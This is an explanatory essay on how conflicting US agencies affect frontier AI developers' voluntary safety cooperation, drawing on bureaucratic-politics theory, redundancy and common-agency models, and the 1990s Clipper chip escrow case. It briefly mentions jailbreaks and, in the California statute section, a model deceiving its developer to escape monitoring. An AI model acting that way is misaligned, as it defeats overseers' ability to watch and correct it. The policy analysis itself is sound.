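# How divided government agencies affect AI developers' cooperation on safety and security

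## The agencies that deal with frontier AI developers, and what developers share with them

Several parts of the United States government deal with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, and they often want different things from them. In spring 2026 the Pentagon (the Defense Department, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) was arguing in court that the products of Anthropic, a frontier developer, threatened national security. That April, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, Mythos Preview, according to two anonymous sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

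An episode like this matters for safety as well as for administration. Federal law does not generally require developers to show anyone a new model before release, so officials learn much of what they know about dangerous capabilities from companies that choose to tell them. A company in a dispute with one agency may share less when another agency asks. It may also reconsider its voluntary commitments, which are safety or security promises that no law requires and that it can in principle withdraw. Or it may cooperate more, to win allies elsewhere in government. Distinguishing these outcomes requires some knowledge of the agencies and what each can do to a developer.

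### Who can buy, test, restrict and sue

The Pentagon usually exercises power over a developer as a customer, by deciding which models to buy and negotiating what its staff may use them for. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), which offers the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman for interviews, says such contracts increasingly set the rules for military AI in place of laws and regulations. The Pentagon can also stop buying from a developer, or go further and designate it a supply-chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it shuts the supplier out of covered contracts. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk early in 2026.

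The NSA gathers foreign signals intelligence and works on cybersecurity, and since June 2026 it has also had the job of assessing AI models. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", those above a classified threshold of cyber capability. Developers can choose whether to give the government early access, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, and the government does not have to tell them the result.

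The Commerce Department both enforces export controls and tests frontier models, with one secretary over both functions. Its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the controls, which restrict giving a technology to foreign countries or to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Under a 2026 export order, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Commerce also runs the government's main testing centre for frontier models, now called CAISSI, which works by voluntary agreement and cannot issue comparable orders. The two offices have different staff and purposes, but a developer that gives CAISSI a model is still giving it to a department that can restrict it.

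The Treasury Department leads an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the June order. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and AI companies can choose whether to take part. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Homeland Security Department, protects civilian federal networks. It can issue binding security directives to civilian agencies such as the Agriculture Department, but not to AI developers such as OpenAI.

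The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House, is responsible for coordinating cyber policy across all these agencies. The June order gives ONCD a seat in most of the consultations but no power to restrict or sue a developer, so the office depends largely on persuasion and its closeness to the president. In October 2026 President Trump also named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as AI czar to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead in AI, as Reuters noted in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

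The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes and represents other agencies in court, so its lawyers usually defend the government when a developer sues it. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Those cases target users, but the evidence may well be on a developer's servers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A false claim about a product can be deceptive, so a developer that breaks a published safety promise takes on some legal risk, even if the promise was voluntary. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer protection laws. California's attorney general can also seek civil penalties under a statute written for frontier developers.

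None of these bodies has a general power to block a model's release. The June order says that it creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. Senate negotiators wanted to create a blocking power, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), but in September 2026 they had only a draft.

### The testing centre and its agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement science agency. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind between the US government and the industry.

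NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute and each company would jointly research how to measure capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on suggestions to each company for making its models safer. The arrangement covered only two companies and, as the Congressional Research Service points out, did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

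In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. He complained of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". FedScoop judged that the main role would stay more or less the same, which looks right for testing. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that a spokesperson called the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements "ongoing" on updated terms. Commerce therefore had an active agreement to test Anthropic's models in the same spring that the Pentagon fought the company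 in court.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). By mid-October the centre had taken its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

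NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's mission is to be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses foreign adversaries' systems and works on test methods with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Its duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which makes it partly an advocate for the companies it tests.

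CAISSI does all this on $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It has also lost two directors since April 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lasted four days that month, and Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in.

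The same story says the centre has stopped publishing its research, and dates the first questions from Congress to August. The claim about publishing is too strong if taken literally, because NIST still lists new material from the centre, including draft evaluation guidance open for comment until February 2027 and notices about models from the Chinese company Z.ai. But Congress asked about reports on how safely certain systems perform, so the claim may be true for American models even if it is false for Chinese ones.

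### What cooperation consists of

What testers can learn from early access depends on which version of the model they get. A commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing only that version shows how well the refusals work but little about what the model could do without them. Developers therefore "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments.

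Developers can also share their own test results, such as how a model did on tests of hacking or biological knowledge and what the company's red team (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) managed to do with it. These results are sensitive, and the Congressional Research Service warns that companies in the June order's voluntary scheme may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-team results.

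After a model is released, the useful information is about what people do with it. A developer can report actual misuse and newly found jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. It can also share threat intelligence, meaning information on which hacking groups are active, what methods they use and which software flaws they exploit.

Developers also share staff time, which is easy to overlook. Agencies need someone to explain how to run the model, why a test gave an odd score and whether a fix worked. A company could meet every term of a testing agreement without sending anyone who knows the answers. Finally, developers publish safety policies that set out which capabilities they would treat as dangerous and what they would do if they found them.

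No federal statute makes any of this a general duty, though an agency can write reporting terms into a contract or demand particular documents in an investigation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires more. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Form of cooperation | What California requires of these large developers |
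|---|---|
| Early model access | Nothing |
| Test results | Published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model; confidential summaries to the state on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Jailbreak and misuse reports | A report within 15 days, but only for a "critical safety incident"; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
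| Threat intelligence | Nothing |
| Staff time | Nothing |
| Safety policy | The developer must write one, publish it and comply with it |

The statute defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers loss of control over a model, if that causes death or injury, and a model's deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if that materially raises catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, counts only if it results in death or injury. An ordinary jailbreak does not count, so the government will normally hear of one only if the developer chooses to report it.

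The statute is stricter about safety policies, up to a point. A large developer must follow its own policy and must not make materially false statements about doing so. But the developer writes the policy and is bound only by the current version, which it can materially change by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois alongside California as states with laws on frontier transparency and incident reporting. Under New York's law, incident reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services, as Davis Polk explains. The law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

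The newest promises at the federal level are again voluntary. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on 29 September 2026 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and form board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to ABC News, the administration had still not said in early November how it would monitor the accord.

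### How much, with whom and how candidly

A dispute with the government can change a company's cooperation without ending it. It can affect how many models the company hands over, how early, and with how many of the safeguards removed. It can also affect who gets to see the models, though the company has less control over this than the agreements might suggest.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a taskforce that the testing centre has chaired since November 2024. Its first members included the Pentagon, the NSA, CISA, the Energy Department and ten of the department's laboratories. By May 2026 it drew on more than ten agencies, and evaluators from across government may take part in the centre's tests. In principle, while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a security risk, its staff could have examined a model that the company gave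 to Commerce.

California keeps incident reports out of public records, but the state's emergency office or attorney general can pass them to the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The attorney general is also the official who can sue a developer.

Candour is harder to measure. A developer can send every file an agreement calls for and still have its lawyers cut the engineers' doubts, and their guesses about what might go wrong next, from the covering report. Those guesses may be the most useful part for a safety tester, but they are also what a company would least like to see quoted against it in court. Outsiders can find public records of agreements and counts of evaluations, but they can hardly check the guesses. If a developer keeps its testing agreement throughout a fight with another agency, that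 is decent evidence about how much it shares but weak evidence about how frankly its engineers talk.

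## Why agencies of one government work against each other, and how a company responds

How frankly a company speaks to one agency depends partly on how well it thinks that agency works with the others. If a single authority directs them all, telling the testing centre amounts to telling the Pentagon, but if they are rivals, the company may be able to confide in one while it fights another. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s over which description fits the US government, mostly using examples from the Cold War. Economists have separately studied how a firm behaves when it answers to several authorities at once.

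### Three explanations of one decision

In 1962 the Soviet Union installed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, explained the decision to blockade in three ways, first in a 1969 article and then in a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*.

Allison's Model I, the rational actor model, treats a government as one person choosing the best way to achieve its goals. In this model, Kennedy's government wanted the missiles out of Cuba and chose a blockade because it would stop further shipments and signal firmness.

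Model II, the organizational process model, starts from the fact that a government consists of large organisations that run on routines, so leaders choose among the options those routines supply. When Kennedy's advisers considered bombing only the missile sites, the Air Force's ready plan was to bomb many targets as part of an invasion. It called for some 500 sorties, although there were about 40 known missile sites, according to Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972). The Air Force had also classified the missiles as mobile, so its commander would not guarantee that a limited strike would destroy them all. A week later, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade, civilian experts worked out that the missiles were not mobile.

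Model III is what people usually mean by bureaucratic politics. Officials with different duties bargain, and the government does whatever results, which may be something none of them wanted. Allison compared this to watching a chess game without seeing who moves the pieces. A spectator will at first look for the plan behind an odd move, but several players may share a side, each with some say over the pieces and each protecting a different one.

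The NSA reportedly used Mythos Preview while the Pentagon was calling its developer a security risk, and each model explains this differently. Under Model I, somebody must have wanted both. Under Model II, two offices followed their own procedures. Under Model III, the ban and the exception were each a victory for somebody.

Morton Halperin, who worked in the Pentagon in the late 1960s, was more interested in why particular officials take the sides they do. *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the first chapter of a book by Halperin and Priscilla Clapp, begins with a September 1967 speech in which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara mostly argued that a defence against Soviet missiles would be futile, then announced that the United States would build one against China. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading senators described the same system as the beginning of a large defence against the Soviet Union,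 and President Johnson said nothing. Early construction looked the same as it would have for a defence against the Soviet Union.

Halperin explains these facts by arguing that officials share some assumptions about the world but see different problems in it, and that each pushes for the decision that looks right from where he or she works. A single national purpose could explain the same facts only if it were a very strange one. One thing officials want is a healthy organisation, and in *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), Allison and Halperin treated this as the main interest of senior bureaucrats. Clayton, in *Allison’s Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*, quotes their definition of health, which is that an organisation needs to keep its influence, carry out its missions and get the capabilities those missions require.

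Suppose an AI developer reports a new jailbreak. A tester would see the report as a useful result, while an export control official may see it as a reason to restrict the model, and a procurement officer may see it as a breach of contract. The developer would get three different replies even if all three people were honest and competent.

### Conflict that a president could stop

Krasner thought this view of government was "misleading, dangerous, and compelling". It was misleading because it hid the president's power, and dangerous because it gave presidents an excuse. If the bureaucracy made the policy, voters would have no reason to remove the president over it.

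Krasner first objects that officials often don't take the side their post would suggest. In the arguments over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the Secretary of Defense advocated diplomacy while the Secretary of State defended the military's prerogatives. In the Cuban missile crisis, two of the most important advisers, Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, were loyal to the president rather than to any department. Elder statesmen who joined the discussions, such as Dean Acheson, had no official post to defend.

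The larger objection is that the president sets up the bargaining. The president appoints the heads of the departments, decides which of them to listen to, influences their budgets and can dismiss them. Krasner therefore argues that agencies make their own policy only where the president is not paying attention, and that they work against each other because leaders have failed to assert control.

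Krasner also rechecked some of Allison's evidence. Allison had blamed a ten-day delay in photographing western Cuba on a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over who would fly the spy planes. Krasner could attribute only five of those days to the quarrel. An engine failure and bad weather caused the rest. But Krasner conceded that Allison's case was stronger on how agencies carry out decisions. Kennedy ordered the Navy to draw the blockade in from 800 miles to 500, and the Navy apparently did not do so promptly, even during a nuclear crisis that took up nearly all of the president's time.

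Twenty years later, Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, restated the objection by asking why a president would bargain with people he can fire. They found two possible reasons. A subordinate may have allies outside the executive branch, above all in Congress, who can make trouble for the president, or may know things the president does not. Private knowledge is a poor basis for bargaining, though, because an official who tries to bargain over a hidden fact more or less reveals that it exists. Bendor and Hammond also cite a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl that tested several models of how presidents and subordinates deal with each other. It found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly where the president and close aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it.

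Their other complaint is that Model III contains so many variables that it is hard to prove wrong. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein judged that some of the conceptual problems remained in the revised edition of 1999.

Bendor and Hammond also point out that officials may fight because they have different goals or because they disagree about how to reach the same goal. A good test could end the argument if two agencies both want to keep dangerous cyber capabilities from foreign hackers and disagree only about whether a certain model has them. But testing won't resolve a dispute in which one agency wants the model for its own operations and the other wants it off the market.

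Bendor and Hammond revive an argument that Warner Schilling made in 1962 about plans to reorganise the armed forces. Schilling argued that merging services into new commands would not end their disputes but would change who heard them, and so perhaps who won. The Commerce Department has both the testing centre and the export control bureau, so its secretary can settle an argument between them. An argument between Commerce and the Pentagon has to go to the White House, though possibly no one will take it there.

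A public fight between agencies can therefore mean that nobody at the top is paying attention, or that the president knows about it and lets it continue. Tallo, in a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that leaders trade off control of their officials against competence, and that those who value competence highly give the bureaucracy more autonomy. Such a leader may accept some contradiction between agencies. A president may also want the contradiction, because a threat from one department can make an offer from another look attractive. Outsiders seldom have direct evidence of intent, but if the agencies keep contradicting each other after the president has plainly taken an interest, neglect is no longer a good explanation.

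The critics were writing about foreign policy and officials the president appoints. A frontier developer also deals with people the president cannot dismiss, such as federal judges and the attorney general of California. A statute may also require an agency to act whether or not the White House wants it to. So some of the conflict a developer faces would continue even under a very attentive president.

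### Why a government might want overlapping agencies

Agencies can also conflict because two statutes give them authority over the same subject. Sometimes Congress intends this, and sometimes a new programme happens to overlap with an old one. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes a court fight between two federal regulators, one for energy and one for commodity trading, over which had jurisdiction.

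Martin Landau, a political scientist, argued in a 1969 article against the standard view in public administration that such duplication is waste. He borrowed an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable machine out of unreliable parts by adding spares. Landau argued that reliability grows much faster than the number of spares, so a modest amount of duplication can be worthwhile. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military procurement, quotes long passages of the article.

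Bendor and Hammond give the formula and an example. The Navy office that developed the Polaris missile set several teams to work separately on the same key component. If each of n teams succeeds with probability p, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same formula applies to testing. Suppose three agencies each test a new model, and each has a 50% chance of catching a certain hazard. All three miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch it 87.5% of the time. To do as well, a single agency would have to be far better than any of the three.

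Landau also argued that an organisation with the minimum number of parts has no way to detect its own errors, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). The same blog gives the example of the Pentagon, which was paying more than $400 million per rocket launch on average and could not tell that this was too much until SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million. Likewise, a testing centre that misses a whole class of hazards may never find out unless somebody else is also looking for them.

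The figure of 87.5% depends on a strong assumption of independence. Norman, a writer on design and human error, tells of a pilot who decided that his three engines could not all be failing because the chance was one in a million. That calculation is right only if the engines fail for separate reasons. The chance is much higher if, say, one mechanic has made the same mistake on each of them.

AI testers are also likely to make the same mistakes, because they may use the same published tests, receive the same version of the model and rely on the same briefing from the developer. Suppose that half of all hazards are easy and half are hard, and that each agency catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each agency still catches half of all hazards on average, but the three together now catch only 63.5%, because they tend to miss the same ones. If they always miss the same ones, the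 second and third agencies catch nothing that the first missed.

Agencies may also work less hard when they know that others are doing the same job. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) built a mathematical model in which agencies choose their own effort, and found conditions under which several agencies do worse than one. In the example above, if each of the three testers relaxes until it catches a hazard only 20% of the time, together they catch it 48.8% of the time, slightly less than one diligent tester would. Ting also found that duplication helps a political leader more when the agencies' aims differ from the leader's, and less when even one agency roughly shares the leader's aims.

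The value of a second agency therefore depends on what it does differently. In *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, Blanken and Lepore distinguish "true redundancy" in military forces from "portfolio diversification", "expanded capacity" and "mission overlap". By analogy, a second laboratory running the same biological test is true redundancy, while an agency that tries a different method is closer to diversification, which protects better against a shared blind spot.

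Jacob Gersen, a law professor, argued in a 2006 article that lawmakers can deliberately give agencies overlapping mandates to make them compete in gathering information and building expertise. Gersen also described the opposite defect, "underlap", in which no agency has authority over some part of a problem. American AI policy has both overlap and underlap. Several agencies can examine a frontier model, but none has a general power to block its release.

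How agencies share authority matters to a company. Two headings in Gersen's *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (2014), "Either-Or Enforcement" and "Mother-May-I", are useful names for two such arrangements. A company has to satisfy both agencies under the first, because either may act. Under the second, one agency needs the other's permission to act, so an ally in the other agency can protect the company.

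Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi set out ways to manage overlaps between agencies in a 2012 law review article. Congress can require one agency to consult another before it acts. Agencies can sign a memorandum that divides the work, or write a rule together. The White House can also coordinate them, which is roughly the job of the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD).

These tools should reduce contradictory demands on developers, but agencies that consult each other also share information. A developer may want both consistent treatment and confidentiality, and better coordination makes its treatment more consistent while somewhat weakening confidentiality. A use restriction, which bars officials from using information for any purpose other than the one for which they received it, could ease this conflict.

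### A firm with several principals

Economists call the developer's position common agency. They call a party that wants something done a "principal" and the party that does it an "agent". (This sense of "agent" is unrelated to AI agents or government agencies.) The usual model has one principal and one agent, such as an owner and a manager. In common agency, several principals try to influence the same agent, each with its own rewards and penalties.

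Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston modelled the general case in 1986. In their model, the principals cannot observe what the agent does, only results that depend partly on luck, and each sets its payments without coordinating with the others. The agent responds to the sum of all the payments. A testing centre that rewards openness and an enforcement agency that punishes it can therefore cancel out each other's incentives, even if each designed its own sensibly.

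Each principal counts only its own gains and losses. If the enforcement agency uses a developer's safety report to win a penalty, it gets the credit, while the testing centre bears the loss when the developer's next report is vaguer. A single authority with both jobs would weigh the penalty against the loss of information and might well give up the penalty. Bernheim and Whinston found that principals acting separately reach the efficient result only in the special cases where they could also have reached it, at the lowest possible cost, by acting as one.

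David Martimort extended this line of work to governments in the 1990s, and in a 1996 article treated a government as several principals regulating one firm. The firm knows something the regulators do not, such as its true costs. The outcome depends on whether the activities the regulators care about are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, so that the firm does less of one when it does more of the other, the regulators compete for the firm's effort, and the firm keeps more of the advantage its private knowledge gives it. If they are complements, so that doing one makes the other easier, each regulator tries to reduce that advantage without considering the harm to the other's work, and the firm does less of both than it would under a single regulator.

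Both cases can arise with AI. Two agencies that need the same few engineers to explain a model are competing for a scarce resource, and the developer can decide which agency to help first. Documentation is different, because a description of a model's safeguards written for one agency can be reused for the next with few changes. If the first agency treats the developer so harshly that the developer stops writing such descriptions, the second agency loses them too.

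These predictions assume that companies act on calculation alone, but real companies also act from habit, conviction and fear of embarrassment. The models are most useful for showing what companies have an incentive to do.

### When disclosure pays

An invented example makes the incentives easier to see. A developer finds a flaw in its own model and has to decide whether to tell the testing centre. If it tells, it gets some benefit, such as help with a fix, but the report may reach an agency that punishes. If it keeps quiet, an outsider may reveal the flaw anyway, and the punishment for having hidden it may be worse. A company that cares only about its expected gains and losses will disclose if

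B + s·r·M > p·q·L

The numbers in the table are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | No chance of exposure | Some chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Benefit of disclosing | 10 | 10 |
| p | Chance that the report reaches a punitive agency | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| q | Chance that this agency then acts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L | Loss if it acts | 100 | 100 |
| s | Chance that an outsider reveals the flaw anyway | 0 | 0.2 |
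| r | Chance of punishment after such a revelation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| M | The larger loss for having kept quiet | 150 | 150 |
| B + s·r·M | Case for disclosing | 10 | 25 |
| p·q·L | Case for silence | 15 | 15 |

Silence beats disclosure by 15 to 10 when there is no chance of exposure, but disclosure wins by 25 to 15 when there is a one-in-five chance that an outsider reveals the flaw. With these numbers, disclosure wins once that chance, s, exceeds one in fifteen, or about 7%. A few competent outside researchers might raise s above that level without any new law.

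The government could also lower p by keeping safety reports away from enforcement staff. Once p falls below 0.2, the company does better to disclose the flaw even if nobody outside will ever find it. This works only if the company believes the reports will stay separate, because it decides based on its own estimate of p. Convincing it is hard, since a developer that knows how many agencies can take part in the testing centre's work may assume that p is high.

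A public dispute can change several of these quantities. It may make a hostile agency more likely to act, which raises q and favours silence. It also attracts reporters, rivals and security researchers, which raises s and favours disclosure. And it may raise B, because a company under attack from one department benefits more from another's goodwill. The theory alone does not determine which effect is largest.

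The inequality also represents disclosure as a yes-or-no choice, but a real company can report a flaw and withhold its engineers' doubts. Outsiders rarely discover those doubts, so the threat of exposure encourages companies to report facts much more than it encourages them to be candid.

If each of five agencies independently has a 0.1 probability of penalising a company that reports a hazard, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. This is the same formula used earlier for the three mediocre testers. Adding agencies therefore raises both the chance that one of them catches a hazard and the chance that one penalises the company that reported it.

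It is also doubtful that the agencies act independently here. An agency may follow another's lead, or it may stand back because the first has already acted. The White House may direct them all. In the extreme case, the five agencies always move together. The chance of at least one punishment then falls from 41% to 10%, but the chance of all five at once rises from 1 in 100,000 to 10%. The average number of punishments stays the same. A company that can survive one punishment but not five will fear a coordinated government more, and Krasner described the government as coordinated, at least on issues the president cares about.

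### Withholding, shopping and over-compliance

Three predictions follow for a developer in conflict with part of the government, and they compete with one another.

The inequality implies that the company may withhold information when punishment looks likely and exposure looks unlikely. The clearest sign would be a decline in what the company shares with agencies that have no quarrel with it, since a quarrel with the Pentagon should affect reports to Commerce only if the company expects Commerce to pass them on. The decline should also start with the information outsiders are least likely to discover.

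A company may instead look for a friendly agency. Suppose the developer in the example can report to a second office, from which reports reach the punitive agency with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3. The expected loss drops from 15 to 5, and disclosure becomes the better choice even with no chance of outside exposure. The company would then share more with one part of the government and less with another, and it would probably ask the friendly agency to speak up for it. This only makes sense if the friendly agency can offer some protection. It cannot do so when an attentive president directs both agencies, and the company would then do better to take its case directly to the White House.

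Or the company may over-comply, giving the government more than any rule requires. A company is more likely to do this when it cannot tell which agency will act next and the penalty for concealment is large, because meeting the strictest demand it knows of helps protect it. Some loosely related evidence on the costs comes from China. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied partnerships between government and private contractors and found that the contractors' compliance costs rose with bureaucratic redundancy, though not linearly. Signs of over-compliance among AI developers would include new voluntary commitments during a dispute, or reports to agencies that had not asked for them.

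A developer can submit more documents without disclosing more information, and its over-compliance on the record can hide what it withholds. Companies also expand their safety programmes for their own reasons, so a commitment that a developer drafted before the dispute began is not evidence that the dispute produced it.

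## Encryption: key escrow in the 1990s and the FBI's case against Apple

Encryption is a good test of these predictions because since the early 1990s some US agencies have asked companies to weaken it while others have asked them to strengthen it. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. The FBI wants to read criminals' messages, while banks, hospitals and the Pentagon want to keep strangers from reading their own. Criminals and these institutions use much the same technology, so a company that helps one side often makes the other's work harder.

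### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between the base and handset of an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly drew up a different encryption system. Matt Blaze, who was then starting out as a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government persuaded AT&T to switch to the NSA's system by agreeing to buy a significant number of the devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model.

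The new system used a chip known as Clipper. In the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), issued on 16 April, the administration presented it as part of a voluntary programme. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a spare key and hands it over only under set rules. The steps below follow the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a committee of sixteen:

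1. The factory put a unique secret number, the unit key, into each chip. The government split every unit key into two parts and deposited one with the Commerce Department and the other with the Treasury.
2. When one Clipper telephone called another, the two agreed on a fresh session key for that call. The chips used it to encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a secret NSA algorithm.
3. The chip also sent a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. This held the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key, scrambled with the unit key. The chip then scrambled the whole LEAF with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips.
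4. Investigators with a wiretap order recorded the call and the LEAF, and used the family key to read the serial number.
5. They took the serial number and the court's authorisation to the two departments, which returned the two parts of the unit key. With the complete unit key, investigators could unscramble the session key and then the conversation.

Law enforcement had a serious case for key escrow. Federal law had let police tap telephones with a court's permission since 1968, and unbreakable encryption would make those wiretaps useless. Promoting weak encryption instead would have exposed people's secrets to thieves and foreign spies as well. Escrow offered strong protection against everyone except an investigator with legal authority. Most calls at the time had no protection, and an eavesdropper could listen in by attaching alligator clips at a junction box. The committee agreed that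 escrowed encryption would give people more privacy than they had, though less than encryption without a spare key.

The FBI and the NSA both supported the Clipper chip but wanted different things from it. According to testimony in *1993 Congressional Hearings* (1993), the NSA designed the chip because it had the experts, and it consulted law enforcement and NIST. But officials told the National Research Council committee that Clipper was largely irrelevant to foreign intelligence, since foreign governments were unlikely to buy a telephone that the U.S. government had announced it could tap. The NSA cared more about keeping strong encryption from spreading abroad, which was the purpose of export controls.

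### A flaw, and one company's cooperation

Blaze found that a user could keep Clipper's strong encryption and disable the spare key. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it got a valid LEAF. But it did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not confirm that the LEAF contained the session key. It could only test a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the rest of the data, so a made-up LEAF had a one in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender could try random LEAFs on a chip until one passed, then transmit it. The call would go through as usual, but investigators would not be able to decrypt it.

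The NSA had helped Blaze find the flaw. Its staff briefed Bell Labs, let Blaze and a colleague post a summary of the briefing online, invited Blaze to their headquarters and sent him home with samples of a newer escrow device. They also agreed that he could publish whatever he learned. Blaze sent them the paper before it came out, and remembers them as "extremely good natured about it". Some AT&T executives were less pleased, but the managers of Bell Labs defended publication regardless of its effect on sales or relations with the government. An AT&T engineer and NSA staff exchanged frank technical information about a flaw that embarrassed both their employers, and neither side had an obvious way to use that information to punish the other.

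NIST (1994) responded to Blaze's draft in June 1994 by saying that the chip still met the government's basic design objective. That was fair for people who used the telephone unmodified, but the people investigators most wanted to listen to had the most reason to tamper with theirs or buy another product.

AT&T made the product the government wanted but kept selling alternatives to other customers. According to Blaze, it was the only company that ever made a full product based on Clipper. By early 1996 it had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of the telephone devices in four versions, two of which had no Clipper chip. The version with only Clipper went mainly to government customers. AT&T did not hide the chip, but its product literature did not feature it, and the National Research Council committee noted that a buyer would have to know enough to ask about it.

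Government purchasing also influenced other firms. The NSA solicited bids for 750,000 escrow cards for military computers, and Netscape and Oracle announced that their software would support the cards. This suggests that the two companies wanted the Pentagon's business, but it doesn't show whether they thought escrow was a good idea.

### Export licences and product design

The government had no power to make private customers buy Clipper, and no law limited the encryption that Americans could use within the country. But the State Department treated most strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad, and the NSA took part in the review. The National Research Council committee said these controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies built, since anyone who wanted a licence had to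 explain the product in detail.

Companies could usually export mass-market software easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The committee could find no analytical basis for that number and suspected a political compromise. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to find one, mostly with ordinary workstations, and by January 1997 it took 3.5 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key.

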